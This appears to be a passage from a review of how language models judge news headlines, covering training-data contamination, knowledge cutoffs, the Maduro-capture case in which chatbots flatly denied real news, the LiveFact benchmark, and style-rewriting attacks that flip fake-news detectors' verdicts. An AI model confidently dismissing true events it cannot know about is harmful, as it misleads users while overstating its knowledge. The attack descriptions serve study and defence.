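A claim counted as contaminated for a model if it passed a threshold on three similarity measures. The share of contaminated claims ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5.2 to 29 percent for Qwen3.5-122B. Some were old stories, like the one about the walrus. Others were new but could be judged from old facts. For example, a model could reject a post claiming that Barron Trump had announced a 2028 Senate run because he was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30.

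He and colleagues then gave the models web search and compared their verdicts on contaminated and uncontaminated claims from the same months. All six did worse on the uncontaminated ones. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest drop in macro F1, from 0.61 to 0.50, while the drops for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were small enough to be due to chance. Each claim had three possible labels, and no model scored above 0.56 on the 154 claims that were uncontaminated for all six. Even with search, then, the models did better when they already had the relevant facts in memory. Two of them also explored fewer different lines of search in those cases.

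The percentages are rough. The method flagged 23 percent of claims for GPT-4o mini and 17 percent for GPT-5.2, although GPT-4o mini's cutoff is almost two years earlier. The model with more recent training data should have had more flagged claims, so the method probably picks up similar wording as well as memory. "Contamination" is also a harsh word for the Barron Trump case, where a model that combined the two facts would be doing what a fact-checker does. The lower scores are still the better guide to how models judge news that nothing in training can settle.

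### Accuracy before and after the cutoff

If memory matters this much, accuracy should fall for items that appeared after a model's cutoff. Several studies have tested this, and their results conflict.

*RealFactBench* (2025) reports a steep drop in accuracy for GPT-4o, from 70 percent on items from before 2024 to 49 percent on later ones. In *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on about 20,000 Chinese news claims and found accuracy about 7 percent lower on claims from after each model's cutoff. These claims averaged 31 tokens, not much longer than headlines. But Quelle and Bovet, in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), saw no sudden drop for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) reports a rise, with GPT-4o scoring 73 percent on claims from before its cutoff and 80 percent on later ones.

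Recycled facts can explain part of the conflict, since a claim's date is not the date of the event it describes, as *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* warns. The mix of true and false items could explain more. He and colleagues cite Fontana and colleagues' finding that performance declined after the cutoff only for real claims. Suppose a model labels 90 percent of unfamiliar items false, whether they are or not. It would be right 82 percent of the time on a set in which nine out of ten items are false, but only half the time on an evenly split set. Fact-checkers mostly publish about false claims, so a model that had become worse at recognising true news could appear to have improved. Overall accuracy before or after the cutoff is therefore weak evidence unless the study also reports results for true and false items separately.

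### From a missing record to a "fake" verdict

A model that rejects true news after its cutoff behaves as if it were following this argument:

1. I have no record of this event.
2. An event this large would be on record.
3. Therefore the event did not happen, and the report is false.

Historians call this an argument from silence, and it is sometimes a good one. If a headline reports that an earthquake destroyed Paris in 2015, a model trained in 2025 should reject the headline because it recalls no such earthquake. Thousands of articles would have described the earthquake, and the training data would almost certainly include some of them.

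How much the silence proves depends on one number. Let *r* be the probability that the model would have a record of the event if it were real. Suppose that the headline is as likely to be real as fake before the model consults its memory, and that the model has no records of invented events. Once it finds nothing, the probability that the headline is real is

(1 − *r*) / (2 − *r*).

For the Paris earthquake, *r* might be 0.99, and the probability falls from 50 percent to about 1 percent. For a road closure in a small town, *r* might be 0.2, and the probability falls only to 44 percent. For any event after the cutoff, *r* is zero, and the probability stays at 50 percent however large the event was.

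The mistake is to estimate *r* from the size of the event without checking its date. This is most serious for major news, because the more coverage an event should have received, the more conclusive the model's lack of any memory of it seems. Events in the months just before a cutoff are also easy to misjudge, since much of the writing about an event appears long after it. Headlines often have no date, so the model may be unable to tell whether the event happened before or after its cutoff.

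A model can also call a headline fake because it remembers something that used to be true. If its training data describes someone as president, a headline about that person's removal contradicts what it learned, and the model may take the contradiction as proof that the headline is false. Both explanations are inferred from what models write, which does not establish how a model computed a given verdict. Models also do not always call an event fake when they have no memory of it. One model in the study by Guo and colleagues confirmed an invented report of 12 killings in China's Jilin province.

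### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On the morning of 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, Cilia Flores. Within hours, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about the raid. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and denied that the US had invaded Venezuela or captured Maduro.

In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes more of the replies, which Wired's executive editor, Brian Barrett, had sent him when asking for comment. ChatGPT suggested that the "confusion" could come from sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, or people mistaking sanctions or rhetoric for military action. Perplexity, a chatbot that advertises live web results, also denied the capture and pointed to misinformation. It added that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president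 as of late 2025", which matches the outdated-fact route almost word for word. Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

ChatGPT's reasons would fit any false rumour, and none of them came from evidence about the raid. They could still have convinced someone who looked online that day, because social media did contain misinformation about the raid, even though the raid itself was real. The European Broadcasting Union's fact-check *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that some of the viral pictures of Maduro in custody were forgeries.

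Wired described the errors as expected behaviour for systems with a knowledge cutoff, which for this version of ChatGPT was September 2024. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), disputes that explanation. CJR's researchers put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR attributes the error to inconsistency in when ChatGPT searches. Searching uses computing power and slows the reply, so chatbots do not do it for every question. An automated routing system determines when they search, and the companies do not disclose how. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so given it fewer computing resources. CJR calls such failures a product defect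 and objects to making users responsible for anticipating them.

CJR's retest on 5 January is weaker evidence because it may have tested a repaired system. Marcus reports that OpenAI had apparently patched the problem within a few hours of Barrett's query. CJR's main point still holds, since ChatGPT could search the web and other chatbots answered correctly on the day. But the routing failure explains only why ChatGPT lacked the news. Without searching, it could still have replied that its information ended in September 2024 and that it could not determine whether the report was true. Its flat denial also depended on the assumption that it would have a record of an event this large.

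### Local news and changing facts

That assumption also fails for small events from long before the cutoff. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM write 92 news stories containing errors. The researchers extracted 1,337 individual claims by hand and asked GPT-4o and GLM-4 to judge each one, using a prompt that gave the date as 1 August 2024.

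Of the claims from the stories it had written itself, GPT-4o failed on 39 percent of those from national and international stories and 80 percent of those from local ones. GLM-4 showed a similar gap. Both models also did better on stable facts, such as the tennis player Aryna Sabalenka's nationality, than on events, such as which court hosted a final. Yao and colleagues plausibly suggest that national news and stable facts appear more often in training data, but they did not measure this.

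"Failed" here covers wrong verdicts, right verdicts with wrong reasons, and missing verdicts, which made up most of GPT-4o's failures. Declining to judge is sensible for an obscure claim, such as one about a free rave in Watertown, Massachusetts. GPT-4o labelled only 4 of the 165 true claims false. Many of the true claims were probably well-documented background facts, so this result does not contradict other studies in which models tended to reject true claims. It does show that a model can leave a question open when it has no record of the event.

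With web search, GPT-4o lost some of that restraint. It gave far more correct verdicts when the prompt included search results, but it also misjudged 24 of the true claims, up from 4. For 114 claims the search returned nothing, and GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them. Yao and colleagues suspect that an empty list after the words "Here are the related search snippets" led it to guess "false". If so, finding no search results had the same effect as having no memory of the event. Most of the guesses were right, but about three-quarters of the claims in this part of the study were false, so guessing "false" was usually correct. The same strategy would do much worse on true local headlines that search engines have barely indexed.

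### LiveFact: judging news as it breaks

A model that lacks evidence should give a provisional answer, but most test sets have no label for one. LiveFact, the November 2025 benchmark described earlier, requires the model to answer "real", "fake" or "ambiguous". Xu and colleagues collected web results for each news event and sorted them by publication date into three sets, ending three days before the headline date, on the date itself and three days after it. The model receives a claim, a short note on the people and organisations involved, and one of the evidence sets.

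In one event, three Chinese astronauts were stranded on their space station. The real claim was that debris had damaged their return capsule and that China was preparing an uncrewed spacecraft to bring them home. The fake claim cited a leaked bulletin about dwindling oxygen. The ambiguous claim was that officials had delayed a docking by 45 minutes to coincide with the evening television news, since published reports might confirm the delay but probably not the motive.

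Xu and colleagues scored each answer against both the claim's final label and the label that the evidence supported at the time. Three days before the event, the evidence usually supports only "ambiguous", so a model that answers "real" may match the final label by a lucky guess.

The researchers tested 22 models, 18 of them in the main comparison. This table gives the accuracy of six models, scored against the evidence key. The last row is the score a program would get by always answering "ambiguous", calculated from the label counts.

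| Model | Three days before | Headline date | Three days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 80% | 82% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 79% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 76% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24% | 67% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 50% | 50% |
| Always "ambiguous" | 84% | 36% | 34% |

Llama-3.3-70B was the most clearly overconfident model. It kept answering "real" or "fake" when the evidence supported neither, although its accuracy on the day was respectable. Its score does not show which label it favoured. When the researchers repeated the test with 4,222 claims from December 2025, the model scored 23 percent on the early evidence, so the result was not limited to one month's news.

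Xu and colleagues measure awareness of uncertainty by subtracting a model's early accuracy on the final key from its early accuracy on the evidence key. Llama-3.1-8B ranks near the top, with a gap of 38 points. But the program that always answers "ambiguous" would have a gap of about 51 points, and Llama-3.1-8B was right only half the time once the evidence had arrived, so it seems to have answered "ambiguous" more by default than by weighing the evidence. GPT-5.2's early score is more convincing because its accuracy stayed high when "ambiguous" was no longer the usual answer. In the main comparison, it also had the highest macro F1 on the early evidence, 0.64, compared with about 0.30 for always answering "ambiguous".

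GPT-5.2 sometimes still answered "ambiguous" after the evidence had contradicted a claim. Of the 1,390 fake claims contradicted by the evidence by the headline date, it labelled 83 percent fake and three real, answered "ambiguous" for 147 and returned nothing for 83. Xu and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for real claims, so these figures cannot show how often it rejected true news.

The models had more information than a headline alone provides. They saw about 34 items of evidence per event, though these consisted only of page titles, outlet names and dates. They could also answer "ambiguous", which a real-or-fake prompt does not allow. A language model wrote the fakes, and they may be easier to recognise than a practised hoaxer's work.

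### Swapping the names

Events from November 2025 were new to GPT-5.2, whose training data ends in August 2025, but later models may well have read about them. Monthly updates are meant to keep the benchmark fresh, and Xu and colleagues added a check for memorisation. They replaced the people, organisations and places in each claim and its evidence with invented ones, so that "Trump", for example, became "Wannetta". The logical relation between claim and evidence stayed the same. A model that judges from the evidence should give the same answer, while one that recites a remembered answer may lose its cue. The test combines two measurements:

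contamination factor = (score on original − score on swapped version) × share of answers that changed × 100

Both the scores and the share are fractions between 0 and 1. To try out the test, the researchers deliberately contaminated three models by fine-tuning them on ordinary instructions mixed with LiveFact's answers. With the latest evidence, this raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 77 to 99.9 percent. On the swapped version, the contaminated model's accuracy fell to 85 percent. Averaged over all conditions, its score dropped by 0.152 and 34 percent of its answers changed, which gives a factor of 5.18, compared with 0.08 for the clean model. The other two models showed a similar contrast.

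The published numbers for the clean Qwen3-30B are not quite consistent. Xu and colleagues report that only 1.5 percent of its answers changed, but its accuracy on the headline-date evidence fell by more than 5 points, which requires at least 5 percent of the answers to change. The accuracies over all three dates imply that at least 9 percent changed on average. Using that figure would raise the clean model's factor to about 0.5, still a tenth of the contaminated model's, so the test does seem to detect heavy memorisation.

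It is less clear whether the test would detect ordinary contamination, in which a model has only seen news reports about the events. The contaminated models were trained on the exact questions and answers for three rounds. News reports would leave a much fainter memory, and the experiment did not include that case. The contaminated Qwen3-30B also scored well above the clean one on the swapped version, 85 percent to 71 percent. It may have learned how the benchmark's fake claims tend to sound, and changing the names would not remove that advantage.

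### Detecting outdated knowledge inside a model

Chatbots would run fewer unnecessary searches, and might miss fewer necessary ones, if a signal inside the model showed that a remembered fact was out of date. Low confidence is a poor signal of this. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, asked six small open models about heads of government, sports coaches, company chairs and owners. Llama-2, whose training data ends in September 2022, named the previous governor, Wolf, when asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024. On average, a model was more confident in 31 percent of such outdated answers than in its typical correct answer.

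The researchers therefore trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the numbers a model computes internally as it begins its answer. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen outdated fact higher than a randomly chosen current one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probe reached 0.83 to 0.95 depending on the model, while methods based on uncertainty or on general signs of correctness averaged at most 0.57.

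An early version of the probe relied partly on the year in the question, since facts about later years are more often outdated. Elbadry and colleagues removed most of this shortcut by using only questions about years after the cutoff. They also gave pairs of models with different cutoffs identical questions about facts that had changed between the two dates. The probe score was higher for the model with the earlier cutoff in at least 97.5 percent of comparisons.

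Elbadry and colleagues' experiments suggest that the signal the probe detects reflects competition between possible answers, such as several people who have held the same post. This makes it closer to a sign that a fact is changeable than to a record that it has changed, since no model can contain a record of a change that came after its training. The signal also seems to have little effect on the models' answers. When the researchers removed it from Llama-2, none of 300 answers changed.

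A developer could still use the probe to trigger a web search, and Elbadry and colleagues report that this gives accuracy comparable to existing methods with fewer searches. It might have helped with a question about who was president of Venezuela. But the probe requires access to a model's internal computations, which users of commercial chatbots do not have. The tested models' training data also ends between 2022 and 2024. Nobody has tried the probe on headlines, many of which, like the one about the walrus in Scarborough, report events that replace no earlier fact.

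## How writing style and genre sway the verdict

A model that has no record of an event and does not search has to judge a headline largely by how it sounds. False stories often sound different from true ones, so this can work better than guessing. But it also leads to predictable errors, such as accepting false headlines that are calmly worded and rejecting true ones that are lurid.

### Why false news often sounds different

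Tone is a sign of whether a story is true mostly because it is a sign of who published it. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, describe reputable outlets as balanced in tone and careful with facts, and unreliable ones as sensational and short of credible sources. Test collections can strengthen the link between tone and truth. Besides the two parts of FakeNewsNet, researchers often use Labeled Unreliable News (LUN), whose fake articles are satire, hoaxes and propaganda. Each of these genres has a recognisable style, so a program could classify much of LUN without any information about the events.

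But a judge that relies on tone will accept false headlines that are written calmly and reject lurid ones that are true. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, call tone a shortcut, meaning a feature that correlates with the label in a collection but does not determine it. Some of their test items follow the pattern of "The capital of Greece is Thessaloniki", whose tone gives no sign that it is false. Lurid stories can also be true. Lai points out that the celebrity site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death in 2009 nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it, and that the National Enquirer, an American supermarket tabloid, broke the story of the politician John Edwards's affair.

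Tone follows truth more closely in some collections than in others. Wan and colleagues found a largely similar mix of moods and styles in the fake and real items in Pheme, a set of Twitter rumours. Tone also varies among legitimate outlets and between subjects. Zhou and Zhang graded the framing of 63,926 headlines that three Chinese outlets published between January and September 2026. The two most dramatic of their five grades accounted for 7 percent of headlines at the state news agency Xinhua and 17 percent at the regional site Jingchu Net. By subject, the share was 7 percent for finance and 25 percent for health. A filter that flagged dramatic wording would therefore catch health headlines at these outlets at more than three times the rate of financial ones, whether or not the stories were true.

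### Keeping the facts and changing the style

To measure how much a detector relies on tone, researchers rewrite articles in another style and check whether its verdicts change. Wu and colleagues did this with articles from LUN and both parts of FakeNewsNet, using test sets with equal numbers of real and fake articles. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite the fake articles in the style of CNN or The New York Times, and the real ones in the style of the National Enquirer or the British tabloid The Sun. A detector that judges content should give both versions of an article the same verdict.

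All 13 detectors in the test did worse on restyled articles, including the ten that had been trained for the task. RoBERTa's macro F1 on LUN fell from 0.82 to 0.52. RoBERTa correctly flagged an article that promoted cannabis oil as a cancer treatment, for example, but accepted two restyled versions of it as real. On the celebrity articles from GossipCop, its score fell by only 3 points.

The best-known number from this work, a fall in F1 of up to 38 percent, comes from LLaMA2-13B, a general chat model that answered zero-shot, rather than from a trained detector. Its macro F1 on LUN fell by 38 points, from 0.71 to 0.33, while the largest drop among the trained detectors was 32 points. On both parts of FakeNewsNet, each of the three zero-shot models lost more than any trained detector did. LLaMA2-13B ended at 0.26 on the GossipCop articles. Giving every article in such a balanced set the same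 label would score 0.33, so LLaMA2-13B must have been wrong more often than right.

Wu and colleagues then built a detector called SheepDog. They trained it on an original, a sober and a sensational version of each article, and penalised it when its verdicts on the three versions differed. It scored 0.86 on the restyled LUN articles. On the original LUN articles it scored 0.93, while no other detector scored above 0.84. LUN's test articles come from different publishers than its training articles, so the other detectors had probably learned house styles that didn't help on the test, which lowered their accuracy even without an attacker.

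SheepDog's training does not protect it against every change of tone. In *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, Guo, He and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite articles to express joy, anger, sadness or happiness. SheepDog's accuracy on PolitiFact articles fell from 89 percent to 72 percent for happiness, but only to 84 percent for anger. It was trained on sensational and emotionally charged text, which may have helped it more with anger than with happiness. That test had only 90 articles, so the order of the emotions could easily change in another sample. On GossipCop, the rewriting made almost no difference.

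Training can also make a detector rely on tone alone. Wan and colleagues trained detectors on articles rewritten so that their style matched their label, then tested them on articles with the pairing reversed. DeBERTa, a model of the same kind as RoBERTa, averaged 80 percent accuracy with ordinary training, but 7 percent when the label was paired with formal or informal language. A score that far below chance means it had learned to classify articles by style alone.

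### Confidence and calibration

A wrong verdict does less harm if the model reports low confidence, because a moderator can send low-confidence cases to a person. This only works if the model is well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches its accuracy.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, for example 90 to 100 percent, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its verdicts that are right:

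expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (verdicts in the bin / all verdicts) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model gives 100 verdicts with 95 percent confidence and 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. If it gives another 100 verdicts with 70 percent confidence and 65 are right, the gap is 0.05. Each group holds half of the verdicts, so the calibration error over all 200 is the average of the two gaps, 0.20. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0.

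A model can have a low calibration error without being useful. For example, a model that guessed at random on a balanced test and always reported 50 percent confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

### Three small models under attack

In November 2026, Singh, Goyal and Sharma used this measure to study the restyled articles from Wu and colleagues in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*. They tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, small open models from 2023 and 2024, all zero-shot. Each model read an article and chose A or B, and the meaning of the letters varied from article to article. Confidence was the probability that the model assigned to its answer, so the study did not directly test the confidence figure that a chatbot writes into a JSON reply.

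The table's under-attack averages cover four test sets, one for each pairing of CNN or The New York Times with one of the tabloids. They are calculated from the ratios and differences that Singh and colleagues publish. The table leaves out the PolitiFact articles, which showed a similar pattern but had only 90 test items.

| Model and collection | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, average attack | Accuracy, worst attack | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, average attack |
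|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LUN | 87% | 49% | 37% | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LUN | 89% | 53% | 41% | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B, LUN | 77% | 51% | 40% | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3-8B, GossipCop | 60% | 37% | 33% | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GossipCop | 62% | 36% | 31% | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B, GossipCop | 59% | 40% | 36% | 0.18 | 0.40 |

Guessing would be right half the time. Under the worst attack, all three models did significantly worse than that on all three collections.

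Singh and colleagues write that the models stayed just as confident under attack, but their figures for Llama on LUN imply a small decline. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, so it was at least 85 percent on the original articles and at most 82 percent under attack. Accuracy fell by 38 points, and someone who saw only the confidence would have had almost no warning of that drop.

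The researchers also looked at how this confidence forms. A language model processes text through successive layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B, and a technique called the logit lens converts the state after each layer into a provisional answer. On original articles, an answer emerged around layer 22, confidence exceeded accuracy for a few layers, and the last layers lowered confidence again. On restyled articles, accuracy stayed near or below chance in the upper layers while confidence remained high, and the late correction did not close the gap.

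#### Which articles the models got wrong

Singh and colleagues do not report results for real and fake articles separately, so it is unclear whether the models were reversing their verdicts or making one kind of mistake very often. The scores do show that the models made both kinds of mistake, because a model that called every article fake would still be right on half of them. To be right on at most 41 percent, a model must have accepted at least 18 percent of the fakes and rejected at least 18 percent of the real articles.

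Rejecting true articles was probably the bigger problem. Llama's accuracy on LUN was about 37 percent in the test sets that imitated the National Enquirer and 59 percent in those that imitated The Sun. Both used the same fake articles, so the 22-point difference must come from the real ones. Since real articles make up half of each set, Llama's accuracy on them was about 44 points lower in the Enquirer's style.

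In another experiment, each article, real or fake, appeared in four tones. Objective and neutral versions raised the calibration error by at most 0.10, and on GossipCop they slightly improved accuracy. Sensational and emotional versions raised the error by 0.22 to 0.40 and cut accuracy to between 58 and 83 percent of its original level. Models that called every sensational article fake would produce about this result. If half the articles were fake, a model that started at 87 percent accuracy would drop to 50 percent, which is 57 percent of its original level. Either the objective and neutral tones made models accept fake articles much less often than the other two tones made them reject real ones, or the fake articles they accepted were offset by real articles that they now accepted too.

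Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, found the same bias when they rewrote articles from these collections with positive, negative or neutral sentiment. Their detectors, which included zero-shot versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, tended to label neutral articles real and positive or negative ones fake. The researchers suggest rewriting every article in a neutral tone before the model judges it.

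#### Unfamiliar text and altered facts

Singh and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own interpretation, which is that the models may be unfamiliar with sensational text from GPT-3.5. If so, they would do worse on any task with it, and the drop would be weak evidence of how they judge truth. Nobody has yet tested this by having the models sort the same rewritten articles by topic. If they could still do that well, unfamiliarity would be a poor explanation. The neutral versions partly address the objection, because GPT-3.5 wrote those too and they hardly lowered performance, so machine rewriting alone does not explain the drop. But GPT-3.5's alarmed prose may be unusually uniform, and another model's might lower performance less.

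Rewriting can also change the facts. A tabloid version of a true story may exaggerate so much that "fake" becomes a defensible verdict. Wu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to check whether the central claims stayed the same when the tone changed, and concluded that they generally did, but GPT-3.5 had also rewritten the articles. It may also have added a CNN dateline or similar mark, and an outlet's name alone can sway a verdict.

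Wan and colleagues found that style had much less effect, which seems to contradict the other study. They had zero-shot Mistral and Llama 3 models judge items from 16 collections in several rewritten styles. Mistral's accuracy stayed within about 2 points of its original 54 percent. Llama 3 fell from 59 percent to 56 with formal or informal wording and to 53 with positive or negative sentiment. Calibration remained relatively stable. Wan and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models are robust because they pick up deeper meaning, but that is hard to reconcile with accuracy so close to guessing. Models that can barely tell real from fake have little accuracy to lose, though this can't fully explain the difference, because the models in the other study started at about 60 percent on GossipCop and still fell to the thirties. The milder rewriting probably matters more, since making a text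 informal changes it less than turning it into a National Enquirer story.

### Real celebrity news that models call fake

Celebrity reporting is often lurid, but it is also often true, so it can be used to test whether current models label articles fake because of their style. In May 2026, Lai published a comparison of two groups of real articles from GossipCop. The 1,421 entertainment articles included a report that Katy Perry and Orlando Bloom were on holiday in the Maldives. The 379 hard-news articles also involved celebrities, but covered subjects such as the toxicology findings in Prince's death. DeepSeek-V3.2 sorted the articles by genre, and its labels matched those of human coders in 93 percent of a sample. Four models then judged the full articles zero-shot, and any "fake" verdict was a false positive because all the articles were real.

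| Model | Entertainment news labelled fake | Hard news labelled fake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The gaps for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are far too large to be due to chance. The two models also often misjudged the same stories. They shared 135 false positives among the entertainment articles, compared with about 52 expected if their errors were independent.

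Claude and Gemini rarely flagged real stories as fake, but a model that accepted nearly everything would have equally low rates, and Lai did not measure how many fakes these two caught. DeepSeek caught 51 percent of 347 fake entertainment articles and wrongly flagged one in six of the real stories. Claude and Gemini may also have remembered more of these old articles.

Memorization could also explain some of the genre gap. Court cases and death investigations get wide coverage, while a couple's holiday may appear on only a few entertainment sites. If GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek had memorized more of the hard news, they would reject less of it even without a bias against gossip. Lai's design cannot separate memorization from bias.

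The models also gave each article a credibility score from 0 to 1. GPT-5.2's scores averaged 0.79 for entertainment and 0.85 for hard news, in line with its verdicts. DeepSeek's scores for entertainment averaged 0.94, which is oddly high because it called 17.5 percent of those articles fake. Even if every article it accepted scored 1, the ones it called fake must have averaged at least 0.66. DeepSeek probably often used the score to report confidence in its verdict, so software that took a high score to mean credibility would have treated many articles DeepSeek called fake as credible.

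#### Rewriting gossip as hard news

To test whether tone alone caused the problem, Lai had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 50 of the real entertainment articles as hard news and gave both versions to all four models.

The rewrites did not reduce false positives. DeepSeek labelled five of the originals and five of the rewrites fake; it corrected three errors but made three new ones. False positives rose from 11 to 16 for GPT-5.2, from one to two for Claude, and from none to one for Gemini. GPT-5.2 still labelled a report on legal filings involving the Kardashian family fake after the rewrite had removed much of the entertainment framing.

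Fifty articles are too few for firm conclusions. GPT-5.2 changed two verdicts from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 18 percent of the time. DeepSeek had only five false positives to begin with, so it had little room to show a clear improvement. The rewrites were also 40 percent shorter than the originals and, by an automatic measure, kept only about half of the names. This gave the models less to recognise or check, which could have cancelled out any benefit from the calmer tone.

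#### Asking for an expert

A different prompt worked better, at least for DeepSeek. Lai told the model it was a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism and should judge the article only by its specific claims.

Because of the instability described earlier, 37.8 percent of DeepSeek's 249 false positives disappeared when Lai repeated the original prompt. Comparing the expert prompt with the first run would have overstated the expert prompt's effect, so Lai counted only the 155 articles that DeepSeek flagged again in the same session. The expert prompt corrected 77 of them, or 50 percent. Recall on fakes was 54 percent with the expert prompt and 51 percent with the original, a difference small enough to be chance, so DeepSeek had not simply become more lenient.

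Lai summarises this as a reduction in false positives of about 50 percent, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. Lai did not try the expert prompt on the 1,172 entertainment articles that DeepSeek had correctly accepted in the first run, and it might have caused new errors on those. In a small pilot with GPT-5.2, the same prompt corrected 3 of 33 false positives but turned 7 correct verdicts into wrong ones.

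### Does style matter a lot or a little?

Style seems to dominate the verdict in Singh and colleagues' study and to explain little in Lai's, but the two studies mostly rewrote articles in different directions. Lai made lurid true stories sober and never made articles sensational. In Singh and colleagues' study, sensational rewrites lowered accuracy while sober ones barely changed it, as in Lai's, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. An attacker would have reason to use either kind of rewrite, a sober one to get a fake past a filter or a sensational one to get a rival's true story blocked.

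Llama-3-8B and similar models are much smaller than GPT-5.2 and probably store far less information about the events, which leaves them more dependent on wording. It is reasonable to expect larger models to be less affected by sensational rewriting, but there seems to be no published test of a current flagship model on sober true stories rewritten as tabloid copy.

Singh and colleagues tested 1,500 articles from LUN and 1,584 from GossipCop, so their finding that lurid wording misleads small models is fairly secure for text from GPT-3.5. Lai's main comparison, with 1,800 articles, is also solid, but the style swap rules out only a large benefit from sober wording, and only for GPT-5.2. The results suggest that a sensational tone can make a small model less likely to judge a true story real, and that a calm tone does not reliably have the opposite effect on a larger one. Something else about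 celebrity stories, perhaps their subject or how little coverage they received, also made GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek more likely to judge them fake.

### Judging by wording alone

In *Too Good to Be True?*, Gambarra, Jerônimo and Campelo instructed models to ignore anything they knew about the events and judge each news text only by its coherence, the quality of its arguments, sensational language, references to sources, and writing style. They collected 92 true texts from outlets such as Reuters and the BBC, and 92 fake ones that sites such as Snopes had debunked.

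The models caught between 94.6 and 100 percent of the fakes. They did much worse on true news. Llama 3.1-70B accepted more than 90 percent of it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 57.6 percent, while GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 accepted less than 40 percent. These were 2024 models, but the failure is striking because the rejected texts were written in sober prose and came from professional newsrooms.

The prompt probably caused part of this, since it told the models to act as fake news detectors and mark false passages. Adding examples of different kinds of falsehood made Llama and Claude each reject about 28 percentage points more true news, though GPT-4o improved by 12 points.

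Gambarra and colleagues conclude that wording alone is a poor basis for detecting fakes. Llama's overall accuracy of 93 percent in the first test counts against that conclusion, unless the model was drawing on remembered facts despite the instruction. The researchers checked for this by reading the models' explanations for only six articles per version of the prompt, and an explanation may omit knowledge that the model used. Better support for their conclusion comes from the articles that mixed true and false statements, where even the best models marked roughly the right passages in only 38 percent of cases. The models could usually tell that something was wrong with an article, but often couldn't locate it.

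### Headlines, and claims with evidence

All of these tests used texts longer than headlines, except for a few of Wan and colleagues' collections. A headline has less room for style, but it also gives a model less of anything else to judge by. Zhou and Zhang's test is the closest to a style attack on headlines, though it had models rate how misleading headlines were instead of judging them real or fake. Replacing a plain verb with a negative one raised LongCat-2.0's rating by 0.33 points out of five and DeepSeek-v4-flash's by 1.06. In 29 pairs of headlines that outlets had published, all four models rated the manipulative version as more misleading than the objective one.

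These shifts may not be errors, since a loaded headline can be more misleading than a neutral one about the same event. Twenty human raters also scored the negative versions 0.76 points higher. But wording moved the models' ratings in much the same way for real and invented events, so the models were reacting to presentation whether or not the event had happened. If a real-or-fake verdict depends partly on the same reaction, true headlines with strong verbs will be judged fake more often.

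Writing style seems to matter less when the model also sees evidence. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), Wu, Ho and colleagues gave 11 open models a claim from a scientific paper together with the table or figure that supported or refuted it. Polishing the claim's grammar or adapting it to an academic style rarely changed accuracy significantly. But cautious wording made all 11 models more inclined to judge a claim supported, even when the evidence refuted it, with shifts in probability of 2 to 9 percentage points. A single hedge such as "approximately" had a smaller effect in the same direction.

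This result agrees with Zhou and Zhang's finding that an article's body reduces the influence of its headline's wording. A model that can compare a claim with a table has less need to rely on the claim's wording. But academic polishing is a much milder change than a tabloid rewrite, so the result doesn't prove that evidence would have protected the models that Singh and colleagues attacked.

### The reasons the models gave

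Lai also read the rationales for 85 false positives on entertainment news (60 from DeepSeek and 25 from GPT-5.2) and sorted them by type of doubt.

| Main reason in the rationale | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private life cannot be verified | 20 | 9 | 29 |
| Entertainment journalism is untrustworthy | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| Both | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Other or unclear | 19 | 10 | 29 |

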